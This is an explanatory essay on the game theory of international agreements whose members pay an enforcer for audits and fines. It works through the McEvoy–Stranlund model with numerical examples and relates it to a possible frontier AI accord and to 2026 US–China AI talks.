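# Size and stability of international AI agreements when verification and enforcement must be paid for

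## Joining an agreement, complying with it, and paying for checks

In an international agreement, each state accepts limits on its own conduct because other states accept them too. Governments have made such agreements on nuclear tests, chemical weapons, fisheries and the gases that damage the ozone layer. A frontier AI accord would be a binding agreement among states to limit or regulate the development of the most capable AI systems. No such accord exists. If governments ever sign one, its members (the states that have joined and accepted its obligations) will want to verify each other's compliance and penalize breaches. Verification and penalties together make up enforcement, which somebody has to pay for.

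The economic theory of treaties, most of it written about pollution, suggests that the cost of verification and enforcement does not simply deter states from joining. The theory starts from a model without that cost.

Courts and police hold people to their contracts within a country, but no institution has the power to make a state comply with a treaty it has ratified, even though international law obliges it to. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, treats this lack of enforcement as the constraint that sets international problems apart from domestic ones. A state is also free not to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and one that has joined can withdraw with sufficient notice, which ends its obligations.

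### Staying out and cheating

When restraint by any one state benefits all of them, as cutting a pollutant that spreads around the globe does, every state has a reason to leave the restraint to others. Benefiting from others' restraint without exercising restraint oneself is called free riding. In *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, the resource economists McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) distinguish two forms of it. A state can stay out of the agreement and enjoy what the members achieve, or it can join and then break the rules. As evidence that members cheat, they cite hundreds of infractions a year under the convention on trade in endangered species, and customs officers' continuing interceptions of CFCs, ozone-depleting gases that the Montreal Protocol bans.

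States can free ride on a treaty by staying out or by joining and cheating, and a treaty that deals with only one of these can fail because of the other. Heavy fines for cheating achieve nothing if a state can withdraw to avoid them, and Barrett concludes that compliance becomes a moot issue when nothing deters states from staying out. A treaty that every state joins can also fail, because members may cheat undetected or may have promised only what they would have done anyway.

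Scholars dispute how often the second of these happens. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, although few treaties specify punishments. Abram and Antonia Chayes took this good record as a sign that punishment is largely unnecessary. George Downs and colleagues argued instead that states comply because the obligations are weak, and that the obligations are weak because nobody could enforce stronger ones. Barrett finds both readings incomplete because they either leave out participation or conflate it with compliance. He adds that states can free ride even in a treaty that everyone has joined, by each promising too little. Climate treaties fit that description fairly well. Almost every country signed the framework convention of 1992, which contained no specific duties to cut emissions. Only 38 accepted emission ceilings in the Kyoto Protocol five years later, as the environmental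 economist Finus (2008) points out in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*.

States that want enforcement have to build it into the treaty. Members can do the punishing themselves, as under the Montreal Protocol. They threaten to restrict trade with states that stay out, and when Russia threatened not to comply, they indicated that it could face the same restrictions. Punishing usually hurts the punisher too, so threats of heavier penalties are less believable. Members can instead leave enforcement to a separate body. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol elected a Compliance Committee, which could cut an offender's emissions quota for the following period. An enforcer is an independent body that members fund to audit them and penalise breaches.

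### How many states join when compliance is free

By the usual test, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). D'Aspremont and others devised this test in 1983 to study cartels, in which each firm wants its rivals to restrict output but would rather not restrict its own. Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994.

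McEvoy and Stranlund set out the standard model, following a later version of Barrett's. There are N identical states, and each either restrains itself or does not. One state's restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit b, and costs the state that exercises it c. Two assumptions turn this into a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each player does best by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated:

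- b is smaller than c, so a state that restrains itself loses c − b by doing so, whatever the others do;
- Nb is larger than c, so every state is better off when all restrain themselves than when none does.

Now let s states form an agreement. Members restrain themselves, outsiders do not, and for the moment members always keep their word, so that checking on them costs nothing. Leaving aside a constant that all states share, the payoffs are

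- for a member: bs − c
- for an outsider: bs

An existing agreement is externally stable because an outsider would lose by joining. Joining would raise the membership from s to s + 1 and change the outsider's payoff from bs to b(s + 1) − c, a difference of b − c, which is negative.

Internal stability depends on what the remaining members do when one of them leaves. If they continue to comply, the leaver receives b(s − 1) instead of the bs − c it would have received by staying, so it gains c − b. A member will therefore leave any agreement that would continue without it. If the departure instead ends the agreement, all restraint stops and everyone's payoff falls to zero. A member then prefers to stay as long as bs − c is at least zero, or equivalently s ≥ c/b.

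If one state leaves an agreement of s members, each of the remaining s − 1 would receive b(s − 1) − c by carrying on, and they give up if that is negative. So a stable agreement needs s members to be enough to cover the cost and s − 1 to be too few. The only whole number that meets both requirements is the smallest s with s ≥ c/b. At that size every state in the agreement is a pivotal member, meaning that the agreement would collapse if it left, and each stays only to prevent that collapse.

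If there are ten states, with b = 3 and c = 7, then c/b is about 2.33 and the stable size is three. Each member receives 9 − 7 = 2, and each of the seven outsiders receives 9. If one member left, the other two would each receive 6 − 7 = −1 if they continued, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If a fourth state joined, its payoff would fall from 9 to 12 − 7 = 5. If all ten restrained themselves, each would receive 23, for a total of 230, compared with a total of 69 under the three-member agreement.

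Oddly, this result implies that participation rises with the cost of restraint. When restraint costs a state more, more states must join before it benefits from membership, so the group must be larger before each member becomes pivotal. But a high cost also means that there is less to gain from cooperating. Barrett finds that agreements tend to be large where they achieve little or, in McEvoy and Stranlund's paraphrase, that cooperation is greatest when it is needed least. Changing only c in the example shows this.

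| Cost of restraint (c) | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten restrain themselves | Total gain from the stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 260 | 52 |
| 7 | 3 | 230 | 69 |
| 16 | 6 | 140 | 84 |
| 28 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

When c is 28, all ten states join, and their complete agreement is worth 20. When c is 4, universal restraint would be worth 260, but only two states join and the world gets a fifth of that. The finding is a tendency rather than a strict rule, since the total gain is largest in the middle of the table. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion using a model of agreements in which members can punish and renegotiate over time. Large gains from cooperation also require stiff penalties against free riders, which are often not credible.

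At least the prediction of small agreements does not depend on the exact form of this simple model. Harstad's (2024) survey of the theory of climate agreements, *On International Cooperation*, reports that at most three countries participate under another common set of assumptions ("linear-quadratic" payoffs). The number can grow once the model allows for investment over time. If many countries stay out, members may prefer a short agreement, in the hope of a larger one later. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested gets a tougher target in the next round of bargaining. The prospect of losing this investment makes staying out less attractive. Harstad counts two global climate agreements that could be used to test such models, Kyoto and Paris, and thinks that is too few to learn much from.

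The model's stability test determines the size of an agreement if one forms, but not whether one forms. Finus notes that having no agreement is also stable, because one state's announcement that it will join changes nothing if every other state has announced that it will stay out.

### Stable membership is not enforced compliance

Barrett calls an agreement that passes both halves of the test "self-enforcing", meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The term has caused some confusion because it does not mean that members comply, which the model simply assumes. Finus describes a split in the literature between models that explain membership while assuming compliance and models that treat membership as fixed and test whether threats can secure compliance.

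Barrett argues that the assumption may be harmless because a credible punishment that deters states from staying out of an agreement also deters members from breaching it. The worst a member can do is behave exactly as it would outside the agreement, so the same punishment deters that breach. Smaller breaches need only smaller punishments, which are more credible.

McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this works only if members can see one another's conduct perfectly and at no cost. In the earlier example of three members with b = 3 and c = 7, if one member openly stops restraining itself, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they stop too and the cheat ends up with nothing. If the breach stays hidden, the other two carry on and the cheat receives 6 instead of the 2 it would have received by complying. All three members face this temptation. They cannot tell who was responsible from a total,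 such as the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a state decides on membership at the start but decides whether to comply every day, and a cheat can count on the others to keep their promises until they notice.

The disagreement depends on how easily members can observe one another. In most treaties worth having, they surely can't do so perfectly, so someone has to monitor them, which costs money. McEvoy and Stranlund have the members hire an enforcer, and each member pays it an enforcement fee, x, on top of the cost of restraint.

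### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

A frontier AI accord could restrict the computing power a developer may use to train a model, the release of models that have not passed agreed tests, or particular uses, such as weapons that act without a human decision. In the model, b is how much one state's restraint reduces the danger to each state, and c is the commercial and military advantage that state gives up. Few states can currently train frontier systems, and the number matters because Barrett sees a huge qualitative difference between a dilemma with two players and one with three. Two states for which restraint is worthwhile at all (c between b and 2b) always form a stable pair, since each is pivotal. Their difficulty would be hidden cheating. If more states could build such systems, states staying outside the agreement would again be a problem.

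The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, which the US government calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House statement, notes that the statement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it covers or what each side must disclose. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system at most, and one of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US,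 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state agency. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase best treated as unconfirmed. Bessent gave the most specific account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, where he said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would limit the use of AI if both sides complied, but Bessent described no way to check. The rivalry has not eased either. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

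President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It binds no state, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Each company is to work with an external auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by government and no single method of testing. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization, by contrast, is a body of states. Governments signed its founding agreement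 in Shanghai on 16 July, and in November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve it, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement too. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, lists the organization's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The list includes neither inspections nor limits on frontier development.

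## The basic model of an agreement whose members pay an enforcer

In McEvoy and Stranlund's 2006 working paper, members can break the agreement unseen, so they pay an independent enforcer to look for breaches and fine the states responsible. The journal version is *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements with Costly Monitoring for Compliance* (2009). Everything else, including the meaning of N, b and c, is the same as in the model with free compliance.

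Models of coalitions often leave out enforcement. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), for example, treats a group that has signed an agreement as a single player from then on, and acknowledges that enforcement is "outsourced rather than modelled". A member that cannot leave may still fail to do what it promised, which the model does not represent.

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, lay out the version with an enforcer as a game in four stages:

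1. Each state decides independently whether to join.
2. The members decide together whether to go ahead. If they do, each pays the fee x to the enforcer. If they don't, nobody pays, nobody restrains itself and the game ends.
3. Every state decides for itself whether to exercise restraint.
4. The enforcer audits members at random and fines those it finds in breach.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, because a state's early choices depend on what it expects to happen later. They therefore work out whether members will comply before they work out how many states will join.

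### Why a member complies

The enforcer spends the fees on random audits, and each unit of money buys α audits. If s members pay x each, the enforcer can carry out αsx audits and so audits each member with probability αx. This probability does not depend on s, because a larger agreement raises more money but also has more states to audit. The fee each member must pay for a given audit probability therefore does not fall as membership grows. For now, an audit always finds a breach if there is one and never reports one that did not happen.

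A member that the enforcer catches in breach pays a fine, f. When a member decides whether to restrain itself, it compares two payoffs:

- if it complies: bs − c − x
- if it cheats: b(s − 1) − x − αxf

The fee appears in both lines because the member has already paid it, so it has no bearing on the choice. Before any fine, cheating gains the member c − b, the net cost of restraint. Against this it has to set the expected fine αxf, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit. It complies if

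αxf ≥ c − b

McEvoy and Stranlund assume that states are risk neutral, meaning that an even chance of losing 8 is as bad as a certain loss of 4. They also assume that a state complies when complying and not complying have equal payoffs.

Members have no reason to buy more deterrence than they need. The lowest fee that is enough makes the expected fine exactly equal to the gain from cheating, and solving for x gives

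x = (c − b)/(αf)

The fee is higher when cheating is more tempting and lower when audits are cheap or the fine is heavy. A heavy fine costs the members nothing unless someone has to pay it, so they set it as high as convention or law allows. A severe penalty can therefore replace frequent inspection, which is a familiar result in the economics of law enforcement.

The earlier example had ten states, with b = 3 and c = 7. Suppose an audit costs 10, so α = 0.1, and the largest fine allowed is 8. A member gains 4 by cheating. To make the expected fine equal to that gain, the enforcer must audit each member with probability 1/2, which costs each member 5.

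The probability of an audit cannot exceed one, so the expected fine cannot exceed f. If f is smaller than c − b, a member gains by cheating even if it is certain to be caught. In the example, this is true for any fine below 4, however large the inspection budget.

### How the fee changes the number of members

A member that complies now receives bs − c − x. This is the old payoff with c + x in place of c, and the argument about stability runs as before. The one stable size is therefore the smallest whole number s for which

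s ≥ (c + x)/b

or, with the fee written out, s ≥ c/b + (c − b)/(bαf).

In the example, (7 + 5)/3 is exactly 4, so the stable agreement grows from three members to four. Three members would each end up with 9 − 7 − 5 = −3 and would not go ahead. Four members pay the enforcer a total of 20, which buys two audits. Each member ends up with 12 − 7 − 5 = 0, and each of the six outsiders receives 12.

The total gain for all ten states rises from 69 to 72, even after subtracting the 20 that enforcement costs. But each member's gain falls from 2 to zero, and the outsiders together receive all 72. A member's surplus is its gain from the agreement, before the fee, minus what it would get by leaving. With four members, the surplus is 12 − 7 = 5, which equals the fee.

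The fourth state joins because the fee makes an agreement among three unworkable. Without the fee, the other three would continue even if the fourth stayed out, so it could benefit from their restraint without joining. When each member must pay 5 for enforcement, three members would lose by continuing, so the agreement survives only if the fourth state joins. This effect does not depend on what the money buys. A fee of 5 that bought nothing would also raise the stable size to four, as would an increase in c from 7 to 12.

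A participation threshold of four would reach the same size at lower cost, but only if states could not drop it later. Under such a threshold, the treaty takes effect only when four states have joined. If compliance were free, each of the four would then gain 5, but three states would still gain 2 each by going ahead without a fourth. If they could drop the threshold when the fourth state refused, it would expect them to do so and would stay out. The fee prevents three states from gaining by going ahead alone, but it also uses up the members' gain.

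### The four propositions

McEvoy and Stranlund draw four general conclusions. The first, Proposition 1, is that fewer agreements are worth making when enforcement costs money. Each additional member brings the world Nb in benefits and costs it c + x. In the example, the benefit is 30 and the cost is 12, so every additional member is worth having. If an audit cost 50 instead of 10, the fee would be 25, and each member would cost the world 32, which is more than the benefit of 30. Restraint would then not be worth the cost of checking it, even though it would be worth having if states could trust one another.

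Fewer agreements therefore form (Proposition 2). An agreement forms only if the smallest group that can cover its costs is no larger than the total number of states, that is, if N ≥ (c + x)/b. If audits cost 50 each, the smallest such group has eleven members, but there are only ten states. Even if all ten joined, each would lose 2. Apart from the borderline case, this is also the condition for an agreement to be worth making at all. However, an agreement that forms may still be far smaller than the best one.

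According to Proposition 3, an agreement that forms despite the enforcement cost has at least as many members as it would have if compliance were free, and usually more. The size can stay the same because the number of members must be a whole number. In the example, a fee of 2 or less leaves the stable size at three, since (7 + 2)/3 is 3. At a fee of exactly 2, the three members pay out everything they had gained, no other state joins, and the total falls from 69 to 63.

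Proposition 4 gives the condition under which the total gain rises. The total is s(Nb − c − x), the number of members multiplied by what each one's restraint is worth to the world after costs. McEvoy and Stranlund simplify by letting s take any value, fractions included, so that it equals c/b when compliance is free and (c + x)/b when it is not. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

x[N − (2c + x)/b]

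which is positive if N > (2c + x)/b. The extra restraint benefits every state, so its value grows with the number of states, whereas the cost of enforcement falls on the members alone. With enough outsiders, the added benefit outweighs the cost.

This condition is too generous because it treats members as divisible. In the example, it puts the turning point at 6.33 states, which implies that costly enforcement raises the total once there are seven. With whole members, however, the four-member agreement that forms under costly enforcement still yields less with eight states, 48 against 51 for the three-member agreement. Each additional outsider adds 12 to the total under the four-member agreement and 9 under the three-member one, so the totals are equal at 60 with nine states, and costly enforcement gives the higher total only from ten upwards.

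Whole numbers also produce jumps, as the following table shows for the ten-state example. An audit always costs 10, and only the largest permissible fine changes.

| Largest fine (f) | Chance of an audit | Fee (x) | Members | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is free | none needed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 69 |
| 20 | 20% | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 63 |
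| 16 | 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 82 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| 5 | 80% | 8 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 4 | 100% | 10 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | no rate is enough | – | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the fine gets smaller, deterrence becomes more expensive and the agreement grows from three members to six, but it disappears when the fine drops just below 4. A government that saw only the growth might conclude that weak penalties are good for participation.

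McEvoy and Stranlund write that any increase in welfare goes to the states that free ride and not to the members. This is strictly true only when membership can take fractional values, because members then break even with or without a fee. When membership must be a whole number, members can end up with a surplus, though always less than b each, since otherwise the agreement could do without one of them. In the row for a fine of 16, a fee of 2.5 leaves members with 2.5 each, slightly more than the 2 they had when compliance was free. The total rises by 13, and outsiders still get 9 of that.

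These gains cannot arise if every state that could usefully join is already a member. Two states with b = 3 and c = 5, for example, each gain 1 from a pact when compliance is free. There is no third state for the fee to bring in, so the fee can only make the pact harder to sustain. The pact survives if the fee is no more than 1 and fails if it is higher. If each audit costs 10, the fine would have to be at least 20, ten times what a state gains by cheating, to keep the fee that low. A frontier AI accord that began with the two leading powers would be in this position, at least while no other state could train comparable systems.

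McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, find the same pattern among firms that agree to cut their pollution so that the government will not impose an emissions tax. If the firms pay for their own enforcement, fewer agreements are possible, but those that form include more firms than if compliance were free or the government paid. More members share the work of meeting the government's target, which leaves each with enough money to pay for enforcement. Self-financed enforcement fails completely if the government wants to end all emissions. An agreement that includes every firm can achieve this, but only if its members do not have to pay for enforcement. Firms that emit nothing would owe no tax anyway, so the agreement saves them no money with which to pay an enforcer. Unlike these firms, states have no authority above them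 that can threaten a tax if they fail to agree.

### When audits make mistakes

Real inspectors work with missing data and faulty reports. McEvoy and Stranlund extend the model to two kinds of error. With probability ρ1, an audit finds a breach by a member that has complied. With probability ρ2, it clears a member that has cheated. The expected payoffs become

- if a member complies: bs − c − x − ρ1αxf
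- if it cheats: b(s − 1) − x − (1 − ρ2)αxf

Both errors weaken deterrence. When the enforcer misses breaches, cheating is less risky, and when it fines innocent members, complying is less of a protection. A member now complies only if αxf(1 − ρ1 − ρ2) ≥ c − b, so the fee has to rise to

x = (c − b)/[αf(1 − ρ1 − ρ2)]

If the two error rates add up to one or more, an audit is at least as likely to result in a fine for a compliant member as for a cheating one. No fee can then secure compliance, so no agreement forms. If the rates add up to less than one, errors have the same effect as any other increase in the cost of enforcement. They reduce the range of possible agreements and raise the number of members that the remaining ones need.

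There seems to be a slip in the working paper's condition for the stable size. It puts the new, higher fee into (c + x)/b but leaves out the wrongful fines that compliant members must expect to pay, which the paper had itself subtracted from their payoff a little earlier. With those fines included, the stable size is the smallest s for which

s ≥ (c + x + ρ1αxf)/b

Suppose that in the example audits wrongly find a violation by a quarter of compliant members and miss a quarter of violators. The fee doubles from 5 to 10, and the enforcer has to audit every member. The working paper's condition then gives six members, each with 18 − 7 − 10 = 1. But each member also expects to lose 2 in wrongful fines, a quarter of the fine of 8, so all six would be worse off than with no agreement. The corrected condition gives seven members, who each end up with 2 after expected wrongful fines.

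The correction makes no difference if the enforcer never accuses the innocent. McEvoy and Stranlund read the Kyoto Protocol's procedure, which gave an accused state a hearing and a chance to submit further evidence, as an attempt to keep false accusations rare. The correction might also be unnecessary if the enforcer returned the fines to the members, but the model has no such refund. The correction strengthens their argument, because it makes even fewer agreements possible and those that form need at least as many members as before.

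Errors could also make states less willing to accept the system. In the model every member complies, so every fine falls on an innocent state. With seven members and a quarter of audits going wrong, the enforcer would falsely announce between one and two breaches in an average round. Governments would find it hard to tell this record from one of actual cheating, and a government that knew it had complied would have good reason to dispute the fine.

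### Needing more members and getting them

Proposition 3 compares agreements that form, and gives the number of states an agreement needs to be stable. The model does not support the claim that states are more willing to join when they have to pay for enforcement.

The fee weakens a state's reasons for joining. Suppose a state has to decide without knowing how many others will join. Its decision matters if it is the last member the agreement needs, or if the agreement already has enough members without it. Without a fee, joining gains it 2 in the first case and loses it 4 in the second. The loss is the cost of restraint minus the benefit the state gets from its own restraint. It should therefore join if it thinks it is at least twice as likely to be needed as to be superfluous. With a fee of 4, joining gains it only 1 in the first case and loses it 8 in the second, so being needed has to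 be at least eight times as likely.

With a fee of 5, as in the four-member example, a state never does better by joining than by staying out. If exactly three others have joined, it gets zero either way, and if four or more others have joined, it loses 9 by joining. The four-member agreement is stable only because the model lets states join when they are indifferent.

Having no agreement is also an equilibrium, as it was when compliance was free. A state's decision to join changes nothing until the number of other members is one short of the stable size, and the fee raises that number. McEvoy and Stranlund acknowledge that they assume states coordinate perfectly. In practice, they note, coordination usually gets harder as more states have to take part, so the larger requirement could prevent a worthwhile agreement. When McEvoy and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory experiment, groups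 reached the higher participation threshold much less often than the lower one.

Visible, step-by-step negotiations would help, because a state that sees three others commit knows that it is needed. But they also give each state a reason to wait. The theory doesn't determine who should go first, or who should belong to the agreement at all. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) notes that when states are identical, it doesn't really matter which ones join, only how many. But each state cares whether it is a member itself. In the example, an outsider is better off than a member by 7 under free compliance. A fee of 5 raises the difference to 12, and every state would prefer to be one of the six outsiders.

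Governments may also object to that difference as unfair. McEvoy and Stranlund suggest that states that strongly dislike unequal outcomes might give up their own gains to stop free riders from profiting. In the four-member example, a member would lose nothing by refusing to take part, since it has no net gain to give up.

### Whether the enforcer can collect

The model assumes that the enforcer can collect its fees and fines. Fees are easier to collect because members pay them before anyone acts, can see who has paid, and can call off the agreement if someone hasn't. But an agreement funded at the lowest sufficient fee has no reserve. If one of the four members in the example withheld its 5, the enforcer could afford one and a half audits instead of two, and the chance of an audit would fall from 50% to 37.5%. The expected fine would then be 3, less than the 4 that a state gains by cheating,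 so all four members would have a reason to cheat. An agreement that had to withstand late payments would need a higher fee than the model's, which might in turn require another member.

Fines are harder to collect, because the state that owes them has already broken the agreement. If the enforcer could collect only half of the fines it imposed, a fine of 8 would deter no better than a fine of 4 that was always collected. The fee in the example would rise to 10, and the agreement would need six members. If the enforcer could collect less than half, there would be no agreement, however often it audited.

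A fined state could also withdraw from the agreement instead of paying. If the game were repeated, the prospect of future gains from membership might persuade it to pay. But a member's net gain is always less than b, here 3 per round, so a fine of 8 is more than two further rounds of membership could be worth. In the four-member example, members break even, so a fined state loses nothing by withdrawing. Members are therefore difficult to punish when the group is just large enough to cover its costs, which is also the condition that makes each of them pivotal.

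McEvoy, who helped develop the model, addresses this difficulty in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (2013). The paper starts from the premise that states are sovereign, so enforcement cannot rely on a strong sanctioning body. Penalties must be large enough to deter cheating and also credible, meaning that someone will actually impose them. Under a deposit-refund system, members pay a deposit in advance and get it back if they comply. In the example, each member would deposit at least 8 with the enforcer in addition to its fee. The enforcer would no longer have to collect money from a member that cheats, but states would have to pay a larger sum at the start, when they are still free to stay out.

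Collecting fines can also cost money. Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009) study emissions taxes within a country and assume that collecting the tax is free but collecting penalties from evaders is costly. Such a cost would hardly change the agreement when audits are perfect, because no member is ever in breach. When audits are sometimes wrong, the enforcer regularly imposes fines, and members' fees would have to cover the cost of collecting them.

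The enforcer in the model is also honest. It makes mistakes, but equally often for every member. Sanchez and Urpelainen (2014), in *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions*, observe that people commonly assume international monitors will report what they find accurately. An enforcer funded by its members might have reasons not to report accurately, especially if one member pays a large part of the budget. If it regularly overlooked that member's breaches, ρ2 would be close to one for that state, which could cheat with little risk while the others kept paying for audits.

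Finally, the model assumes that a fine can only strengthen a state's reasons for complying. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan argue that too much coercion by third parties may weaken the cooperation that would otherwise sustain an agreement. The evidence they cite comes from studies of contracts between individuals, so it is at best suggestive about governments. If governments respond the same way, hiring an enforcer would increase the temptation to cheat that the enforcer has to deter, and the fee of (c − b)/(αf) would be too low.

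## Theory with fixed costs, unequal members and outside funding

In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, the fee per member stays the same however many states join. Real inspectorates also have fixed costs, such as laboratories, monitoring stations and permanent staff. Each member's share of these costs falls as more states join, but this doesn't give outsiders a reason to join.

### A bill of fixed size

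Suppose the enforcer costs a fixed amount F, which is enough to deter cheating at any level of membership, and the s members split it equally. Each member then receives

bs − c − F/s

McEvoy and Stranlund do not work through this case. The figures below are a new calculation for the ten-state example (b = 3, c = 7), with a bill of F = 22.

Four members would each pay 5.5 and end up with 12 − 7 − 5.5 = −0.5, so they would not go ahead. Five members would each pay 4.4 and end up with 15 − 7 − 4.4 = 3.6. Each of the five is pivotal, because if one left, the other four would lose 0.5 each by carrying on and would therefore stop. The leaver's payoff would fall from 3.6 to zero.

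A sixth member would reduce each existing member's share from 4.4 to 3.67. The newcomer, which paid nothing as an outsider, would pay 3.67 and lose another 4 by restraining itself, so its payoff would fall from 15 to 7.33. The other five would together gain 18.67, more than enough to compensate it for joining. But no payments among the six could keep them all in, because any member could leave without ending the agreement and receive 15, while the six earn only 7.33 each on average.

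Members can pay the bill if s(bs − c) ≥ F, and the stable size is the smallest s that meets this condition.

| Fixed bill (F) | Members | Share of each | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 69 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 63 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| 22 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 15 | 93 |
| 40 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 24 | 84 |
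| 230 | 10 | 23 | 0 | – | 0 |

Membership grows with the bill, as it did with the per-member fee. Raising the bill from 20 to 22 brings in a fifth member and increases the total gain from 72 to 93. Raising it further to 40 brings in nobody and eliminates the members' own gain. If the bill exceeds 230, all ten states together cannot pay it and no agreement forms.

In the basic model, a member's net gain is always less than b. With fixed costs, it can exceed b (3.6 in the five-member agreement, where b is 3), because the last state to join adds its restraint and also reduces the other members' shares of the fixed costs. Members then have slightly more to lose if the agreement ends, so fines are easier to collect.

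### Which divisions of the bill keep every member in

The condition s(bs − c) ≥ F requires the members' combined surplus to cover the bill, F. The same test works when members differ. A member stays only if its fee is no larger than its surplus. If members can also pay one another and their surpluses add up to at least F, the bill can be divided so that everyone stays. If the total is smaller, any division charges at least one member more than its surplus.

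A member's surplus depends on whether it is pivotal. For state i, with its own benefit bᵢ and cost cᵢ, the surplus is

- if the agreement would collapse without it: bᵢs − cᵢ
- if the others would carry on: bᵢ − cᵢ

The second amount is negative for any state that would not show restraint on its own. Such a state contributes nothing to the costs and has to be paid to remain a member.

Suppose only five states could take part and restraint costs each of them 7. Each member's restraint is worth 6 to state A, 3 to state B and 2 each to C, D and E. If all five join, their surpluses before paying the enforcer add up to 40. If the enforcer costs 30, all five are pivotal, since no four of them could afford it. The table shows three ways to divide the enforcer's cost.

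| State | Surplus | Equal shares | In proportion to surplus | In proportion to audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 6 | 17.25 | 1.5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C, D and E (each) | 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

Equal shares fail because C, D and E would each pay twice their surplus. Charging each state for the audits it needs is even worse, because states that benefit less from restraint gain more by cheating. C, D and E would each gain 5, compared with 1 for A, so if the fine is the same for all, the enforcer has to audit each of them five times as often as A. The states with the smallest surpluses would then pay the most. Only dividing the cost in proportion to surplus keeps all five states in the agreement, and A then pays more than half of it.

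A lower enforcement cost could make this five-member agreement unstable. If the enforcer cost 22, A, B and two of the small states could pay for it, because their surpluses would total 24. None of the small states would then be pivotal in an agreement of five, and each would have to receive 5 to stay. The five members' total surplus would fall from 40 to 16, which is less than the 22 needed, so the stable agreement would have four members.

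Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, build a class of sharing rules on this test. Each member first receives what it would get by leaving, and the members then divide whatever remains in any fixed proportions. In the example, 10 remains after the bill of 30. Dividing it equally would give each state 2, so A would pay 21, B would pay 6 and the others 1 each. Eyckmans and Finus show that the same agreements are stable whichever proportions the members use.

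They call the scheme "almost ideal" because it stabilises the agreements with the highest total payoff for the world among those that could be stable under some division. It cannot stabilise a better agreement whose total surplus is too small.

Transfers of this kind help only when states differ. If all members are identical, each needs the same amount to stay, and none has anything to spare for another. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) cites several papers that find more scope for large agreements among unequal states, including one by Hans-Peter Weikard on an optimal sharing rule. In practice, a member's surplus is hard to measure because it depends on what its government would do if it left, which only that government knows. Each member would pay less by claiming that it could easily do without the agreement.

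### Sharing the gains by order of joining

In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, by Michel Grabisch and colleagues, countries join or leave an agreement one at a time. Each country in the final agreement receives what it added to the members' joint payoff when it joined. This approach avoids having to work out what members would do if they left. In the paper's four-country example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4, which would cut its emissions only to benefit the others.

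Only pairs of harmed countries are stable in this example. Countries decide whether to stay by comparing their payoffs before transfers, and the sharing rule applies only after membership is settled. Applying the surplus test to the paper's payoffs shows what would change if members could promise each other transfers in advance.

| Agreement | Joint payoff | Total that members would get by leaving | Surplus |
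|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18.06 | 17.64 | 0.42 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 21.74 | 22.17 | −0.43 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 23.44 | 23.19 | 0.26 |
| All four | 27.81 | 29.00 | −1.19 |

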